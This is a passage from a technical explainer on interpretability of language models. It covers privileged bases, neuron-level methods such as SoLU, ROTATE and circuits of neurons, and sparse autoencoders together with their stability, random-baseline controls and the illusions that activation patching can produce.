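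SoLU alone made the models perform like standard models 30 to 50 percent smaller. An extra LayerNorm after it restored performance, but Elhage and colleagues suspect that it also restored some of the superposition. LayerNorm gives the same output if its whole input shrinks by a constant factor:

$$\text{LN}(\alpha x) = \text{LN}(x), \qquad \alpha > 0 .$$

If SoLU shrinks an activation because its features are spread out, LayerNorm enlarges it again before it reaches the next weights. Researchers look at the values before this LayerNorm, where the spread-out features are small and easy to miss. Elhage and colleagues found theoretical and empirical evidence that SoLU hides some features in this way while making others easier to read. They still consider SoLU a net gain because people can understand more of the neurons. However, the share of readable neurons overstates how much more of the network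 people can understand.

A later approach restricts the weights by making most of them zero. OpenAI trained models similar to GPT-2 this way, so that each neuron has only a few dozen connections, according to its *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*. The technical paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, reports that the circuits for simple tasks often contain neurons and residual-stream coordinates that match natural concepts. Making the weights sparser also makes the models less capable.

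A limit on non-zero weights also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, which makes its readable coordinates less surprising. The limit breaks the rotation symmetry because rotating a weight vector can change how many of its entries are non-zero. For example, rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has two non-zero entries instead of one.

### Automatic descriptions

Another response is to keep ordinary models and automate the reading of their neurons. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills et al., 2023) did this for GPT-2, using only text and the activations it produces. A language model looks at passages that activate a neuron and writes a short description of the neuron. A simulator then predicts the neuron's activation on each token from the description alone, and the description is scored by how well the predictions match the real activations.

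Choi and colleagues developed the method further in 2024 for Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They generated 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the one that best helped a specially trained simulator predict the neuron's activations. The selected descriptions scored higher than human-written ones on automated measures.

A high score is compatible with a polysemantic neuron. Suppose the description of neuron 1 in the three-feature example mentions only A, and the simulator predicts 1 whenever A is present and 0 otherwise. If each feature is present on 1 percent of inputs, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is

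$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1 + 0.7^2}} \approx 0.82 .$$

The description would look excellent even though it leaves out half of the inputs that activate the neuron. Showing that the neuron's axis is special would also require a control that uses a rotated basis.

### Splitting a neuron's weights

If a neuron mixes several concepts, one can try to separate them instead of summarising them in a sentence. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) does this with ROTATE, a method that works on the neuron's weights. In recent models, a neuron has two weight vectors that read from the residual stream and one that writes to it. Multiplying any of these vectors, $w$, by the matrix $U$ that produces the logits gives one score for each token in the vocabulary.

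If a weight vector stands for a single concept, a few related tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should score near zero, giving the distribution of scores high kurtosis. To test this, Avrahamy and colleagues compared neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90 percent of the random neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95 percent in OLMo 7B.

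ROTATE then searches for the parts of a weight vector that have this property.

1. Start from the neuron's weight vector $w$ and look for a rotated version $v$ that minimises

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v).$$

The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the rest keeps $v$ close to the original direction.

2. Mask the tokens with the most extreme scores, so that the next search has to find something else.
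3. Repeat this 50 times for each weight vector. The resulting vectors are the neuron's "vocabulary channels".

To test whether these channels match their neurons' behaviour, the researchers sampled 100 neurons from each layer. They had a language model describe each channel and write 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if its neuron was significantly more active on the matching texts. For comparison, they used the sparse autoencoder features that best aligned with the same weights, and described those features in two ways.

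| Model and layer | ROTATE channels that passed | Better sparse-autoencoder baseline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% |

Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from a neuron's reading weights. The neuron's activation fell almost to zero on inputs that matched the removed channel best, but hardly changed on inputs that matched other channels. Some drop was bound to occur, because they chose the inputs for their alignment with the removed direction. The small change on the other inputs is better evidence that the channels are separate parts of the neuron.

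They then combined the channel descriptions into descriptions of 150 whole neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had a language model compare them with descriptions from Choi and colleagues. ROTATE's descriptions had the largest advantage on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, where they won 63 to 69 percent of comparisons. On the top 100 texts, ROTATE nearly tied with another baseline, which combined top-activating texts with vocabulary scores. This fits the three-feature example, in which a description based on the strongest activations misses whatever activates the neuron more weakly.

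Unlike automatic description, ROTATE needs no text for its search, only the model's weights, although its channel descriptions also draw on activating examples. It takes its axes from the vocabulary instead of the stored coordinates. Rotating the residual stream changes $w$ and $U$ together and leaves the token scores unchanged. Vocabulary axes should suit concepts that correspond to particular words better than more abstract ones. Because ROTATE analyzes one neuron at a time, it can list the concepts a neuron mixes but does not find the other neurons that share each concept.

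### Circuits made of neurons

Many researchers concluded from polysemanticity that neurons are the wrong units for tracing a computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) write in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that interpretable features typically combine extremely many neurons, so circuits made of neurons are unmanageably large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of learned features.

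They used sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The measure $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two verbs. A circuit $C$ is a set of units that keep their normal values while every other unit is fixed at its average. Its faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

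where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit fixed. A perfect circuit scores 1. The same formula should give 0 when the units in the circuit are fixed instead and all the others are left alone. For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues chose the units using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others, with Llama 3.1 8B as the main model. They also report supporting results for two Gemma 2 models.

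Earlier comparisons underrated neurons, partly because they used the MLP layer's output, a residual-stream vector without a privileged basis. Circuits built from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from output coordinates, which Arora and colleagues attribute to the element-wise nonlinearity. The output vector also has fewer coordinates, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of axes. Comparing the neurons with a random rotation of them would isolate that effect.

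Circuit size also depended on the method for selecting units. With integrated gradients, a common way to estimate each unit's effect on the output, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. The gap closed with RelP, which holds parts of the network's nonlinear operations constant and multiplies each unit's change in activation by its gradient. About 200 neurons then gave almost perfect scores. RelP takes one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in these experiments. Both methods require gradients, so neither could find these circuits from recorded activations alone.

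Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The automatic search found 257 neurons for this question. They picked out 23 of these with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Scaling a group's activity up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For instance, suppressing the Texas group led the model to name the capital of another state. For most of the 50 such questions tested, scaling a single neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

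The 23 neurons make up about 9 percent of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. Some descriptions fit only loosely. For example, one neuron in the group for saying "Austin" responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections are even harder to interpret, since a circuit with just over 80 percent faithfulness on the verb task needed about 100,000 of them.

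The neurons in a small circuit can also each have several meanings. In the toy network where each feature has its own pair of neurons, the circuit for any one feature contains two of the five neurons, yet each neuron takes part in four features. The verb sentences vary only one grammatical property, so they can't show what else the same neurons do in other text. This may explain much of the conflict with Dunefsky and colleagues, since a unit that serves one narrow task well may describe a concept poorly across all text.

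### What a privileged basis guarantees

A nonlinearity guarantees that the axes matter to the computation, so it is reasonable to ask what a single neuron represents, but a neuron need not represent just one feature. The toy-model paper distinguishes a fully basis-aligned layer, in which each feature lies on one axis, from a partially aligned one, in which each feature involves only a few axes. The small circuits suggest that MLP layers are at least partially aligned, although tests on two model families and a few tasks cannot settle the question. Neurons that recur across training seeds may be closer to full alignment, but they are a small minority.

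The rotated control does not distinguish between these two kinds of alignment. A layer whose neurons each respond to four features could easily beat its rotated copy, in which every unit would mix all the features. Passing the control would show that the axes are special, but a researcher would still have to check each neuron's description against its weaker activations to see what else the neuron responds to.

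## Sparse autoencoders and the choice of a learned basis

If neither residual-stream coordinates nor MLP neurons correspond to features, a researcher can try to learn the features' directions from the activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. The dictionary can hold more directions than the activation has coordinates, so in principle the method can find features even when the basis is arbitrary and the features are in superposition.

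### How a sparse autoencoder works

An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a longer list $z$ of non-negative numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from $z$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of $z$ gives its strength. Together they make up one dictionary feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

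$$L = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i z_i .$$

A larger $\alpha$ leaves fewer entries of $z$ active and makes the reconstruction less accurate. The columns have a fixed length of one because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns to compensate. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, suppose the dictionary contains the directions of A, B and C. If only C is present, the activation is (0.7, 0.7). The decoder could rebuild it from A and B at strength 0.7 each, for a total of 1.4, or from C alone at strength 0.99. The penalty is lower for C alone, which is the correct answer. If A and B are both present, the activation is (1, 1), and the penalty is again lower for C alone (1.41 against 2), even though C is absent. The method depends on such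 combinations being rare.

### Rotating the activations

Suppose we multiply every activation by a rotation $Q$ and adjust the autoencoder to match:

$$\widetilde W_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}Q^\top, \qquad \widetilde W_{\text{dec}} = Q\,W_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \widetilde b_{\text{dec}} = Q\,b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder then computes

$$\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}Q^\top(Qx - Qb_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) = z ,$$

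so the feature activations and the penalty are the same as before. The decoder returns $QW_{\text{dec}}z + Qb_{\text{dec}} = Q\hat x$, and the reconstruction error is also unchanged, because $\|Qx - Q\hat x\| = \|x - \hat x\|$. The columns keep their length of one. Every dictionary for the original activations therefore has an equally good rotated counterpart, and the objective does not depend on the stored basis.

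The ReLU and the penalty depend on the coordinates of $z$, which the rotation does not change. In effect, the dictionary supplies the privileged basis instead of the model. This means that a rotated control provides little information about a sparse autoencoder, for the same reason that it provides little about a refitted probe. It also means that the method ignores the neuron axes even in an MLP layer, where the nonlinearity makes them informative.

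The training procedure depends slightly more on the choice of basis than the objective does. Both studies that established the method used Adam, whose step sizes depend on the axes in which the weights are stored. Training on rotated activations would therefore follow a different path, even if the starting weights were rotated to match, and could produce a different dictionary. No published work seems to have measured this effect, which could be compared with the large effect of changing the random seed.

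### Learned features against stored units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They compared the learned directions with the stored coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components (directions chosen to be as statistically independent as possible).

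They took 150 directions of each kind at each layer and scored them with the automatic method that Bills and colleagues had used on GPT-2's neurons. Here GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, and the score was the correlation between GPT-3.5's predictions and the real activations on ten passages, half strongly activating and half random. The learned features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers. In layer 4 they scored only about as high as independent components, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. Individual scores varied widely, and the first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

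The stored coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions. With only 150 of each, though, a difference as small as the one De Varda and colleagues measured could easily go unnoticed. The learned features also kept their advantage when the dictionary had fewer directions than the stream had coordinates, so at least part of the gain came from choosing better directions rather than from having more of them.

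The reconstructions left out information that the model uses. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations of one Pythia-70M layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Their method also worked less well on MLP layers, where many dictionary features never became active.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose the harder comparison, with MLP neurons. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and recorded 8 billion activations. Their main dictionary had 4,096 features, of which they excluded 460 that were never or almost never active.

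| Test | Dictionary features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median score from a human annotator | 12 | 0 |
| Accuracy in predicting which tokens a unit promotes (chance is 50%) | 74% | 58% |
| Median correlation with the best match in a second model | 0.72 | 0.46 |

One of the researchers scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant that the annotator could not form a hypothesis. The sample included weak activations as well as strong ones to avoid interpreting a unit only from its top examples.

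The second test is better evidence that the features matter to the model. Claude, Anthropic's language model, described each unit from the text that activated it, then used the description to guess which output tokens the unit made more likely. The autoencoder was not trained on these effects. The third test is weaker, because each dictionary feature had about eight times as many possible partners as a neuron did.

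One dictionary feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activate the feature. The feature's direction has weights of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons. The neuron that correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone reading the neurons one at a time would have missed the feature.

Replacing the MLP activations with their reconstructions preserved 79 percent of the layer's contribution to predicting text. Reconstructions from a dictionary of 131,072 features preserved 94.5 percent.

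### What replaces the old assumption

A sparse autoencoder requires that features be linear directions, that only a few be active at once, and that the dictionary have a suitable size. The features don't have to line up with the stored coordinates.

Dictionary size matters because features split as the dictionary grows. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three, which responded mainly to letters, to digits, and to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 they found many more. They conjecture that an ideal set of features exists and that smaller dictionaries summarise it. Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, with no setting that was clearly right. They take this as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition.

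The method still needs only activations from the model, but it needs many more of them and a separate training run for each layer. Cunningham and colleagues trained on 5 to 50 million activations, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. In a 2026 study of larger models, each run used 500 million tokens and took about 12 hours.

One could also train the language model itself to have readable neurons, but this requires far more access to the model. Bricken and colleagues tried this by forcing neurons to be sparsely active, then abandoned the approach. They explain why using an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the average loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.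 Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports more success with a model that keeps only its strongest neuron activations. Automatic descriptions of its neurons distinguished active from inactive examples with 86.6 percent accuracy, compared with 66.7 percent for an ordinary model of the same width. The test sampled active examples in proportion to how strongly they activated the neuron, so it could miss unrelated features that activate the neuron weakly.

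### Dictionaries from different seeds

If a dictionary recovered the model's own features, training it again from different random weights should give the same result. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose tested this with two TopK autoencoders for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same data in the same order, with 32,768 features each.

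They paired the features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of features were shared. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. After nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other dictionaries.

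Many of the unshared features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. A single dictionary can therefore omit readable features and include ones that would not recur in another dictionary. Overlap was higher for smaller dictionaries and for autoencoders trained with the sparsity penalty instead of TopK. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide activation space but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

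Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more favourable account. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The average was about 75 percent. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. The figure is higher partly because they used a looser criterion, comparing only decoder directions, but the model, layer and dictionary size also differed.

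Removing the unstable features damaged reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs find the same subspace but different directions within it. In 2015, Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the units of separately trained AlexNets. The axes inside these subspaces would then still be arbitrary, even though the dictionary as a whole does not depend on the stored coordinates.

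However, the subspaces spanned by the unstable features effectively cover about 60 percent of the stream's dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would already contain about 60 percent of a typical vector's squared length. A classifier trained on one dictionary to recognise unstable features from their directions worked nearly as well on another, which is better evidence that something is reproducible.

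Researchers can use this stability to choose features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, built new dictionaries from the most stable ones and trained them briefly. The new dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones. Choosing stable features makes dictionaries more repeatable, but a feature could recur because of the text or the training method.

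### Random networks and random dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each dictionary feature, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

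A dictionary can find readable features in the activations of a random network because text itself has sparse structure. Most words appear rarely, and the network still gives the same word related activations each time. These features reflect the data rather than anything the network has learned.

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control on their one-layer model by shuffling its weights. They found many single-token features and could make little sense of the rest. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer difference between trained and random networks in the smallest models.

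Trained and random networks still differ in ways that the scores don't measure. In trained models, features from later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features from random networks continued to respond to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues treat this variety as a rough sign of abstraction and recommend random networks as a routine baseline.

Another option is to randomise the dictionary, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In one version, they let each decoder direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. Descriptions of this dictionary's features were 88 percent accurate, against 90 percent for a fully trained dictionary, and it explained 79 percent of the variance, against 85 percent. It did as well as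 the trained dictionary (0.73 against 0.72) in a test of whether changing a few features can edit one fact without disturbing others.

A direction can change considerably in training and still have a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point. For example, it can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, the best of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature.

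Fixing the decoder at random directions is a stricter test, though the encoder can still learn. Explained variance fell to 58 percent, and editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. But at one sparsity level, the best single feature for each concept classified text with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as with full training. Some of the usual measures therefore provide very little evidence about whether the directions are right.

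Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent and the other three recovered almost none.

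Recovering a feature's direction in the decoder may not be enough either, because the encoder can still fail to detect the feature. Bal (2026), an independent researcher, also used artificial data with known features in the preprint *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. In a well-trained autoencoder, 9 percent of the decoder directions that matched a true feature with a cosine of at least 0.9 never became active when that feature was present. In a degraded autoencoder, the share was up to 77 percent.

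Dictionaries have also performed poorly in practice. Korznikov and colleagues cite a probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues as evidence that dictionaries generalise poorly across tasks, and two other studies from 2025 in which they did badly in applications. A linear probe is hard to beat because it can use any direction, including the one the encoder uses to detect a dictionary feature. With enough labelled examples, it should therefore classify at least as well as any single feature. Dictionaries are more useful when nobody has labels or knows what to look for, as with the feature for base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

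Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders themselves. This seems fair, since a trained dictionary is not necessarily wrong just because a random one can satisfy the same measure. But the results do mean that readable features and good reconstruction are not enough to identify the model's own basis. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests the measures themselves, using deliberately damaged dictionaries and a perfect dictionary that contains the true features. A sound benchmark should rank the perfect dictionary first.

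### Changing behaviour through an unused direction

Researchers often test a direction by patching it, which means replacing an activation's component along that direction with its value from another input. If $v$ has length one, and $h$ and $h'$ are the activations for the two inputs, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v .$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that when a researcher is free to choose any direction $v$, the output can change as expected even if the model does not use $v$ to represent the property that differs between the inputs.

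Their example is a network with three hidden units. It turns an input $x$ into $h = (x, 0, x)$ and computes the output as $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Unit 1 varies with the input but does not affect the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero. Unit 3 carries the input to the output. The table shows what happens when the network receives the input 1 and we patch in values from the input 5.

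| Direction patched | Hidden units after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2 equally, (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the last direction has the same effect as patching unit 3, but through a pathway that the network does not otherwise use. Normally, neither unit 1 nor unit 2 carries anything to the output. The patch adds half of the difference between the inputs' unit 1 values to unit 2, and unit 2's output weight of 2 restores the difference to full size.

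This description relies on the stored units, but the hidden layer has no nonlinearity to single them out. Makelov and colleagues point out that, after a suitable rotation, the diagonal direction becomes the unit that carries the input to the output, and the other two become an ignored unit and an inactive one. Calling one direction real and the other an illusion is therefore arbitrary in this small network. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream, so the architecture gives some reason to make the distinction.

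They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. After "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary" rather than "John". They patched in activations from the same sentence with the first two names swapped, and searched the eighth MLP layer for the direction where patching most shifted the prediction towards the wrong name. Patching that direction reduced the difference between the two names' logits by 46.7 percent. Patching the layer's entire activation, which includes that direction, increased the difference by 8 percent, so the layer does not normally carry this information.

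Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the layer's activation space have no effect on anything later. After the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in these dimensions, the patch reduced the difference by only 13.5 percent. A direction they found in the residual stream with the same search kept nearly all of its effect after a similar removal (140.7 percent before, 127.5 percent after).

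Sparse autoencoders are less exposed to this problem because they do not search for directions that change the output. But their reconstruction error depends on all variation in the activations, including variation along directions that later weights map to zero. A dictionary feature in an MLP layer could therefore combine one of these directions with an inactive one. Before treating a successful patch as evidence that the model uses the feature, a researcher can remove the component that later weights map to zero and check whether the effect remains.
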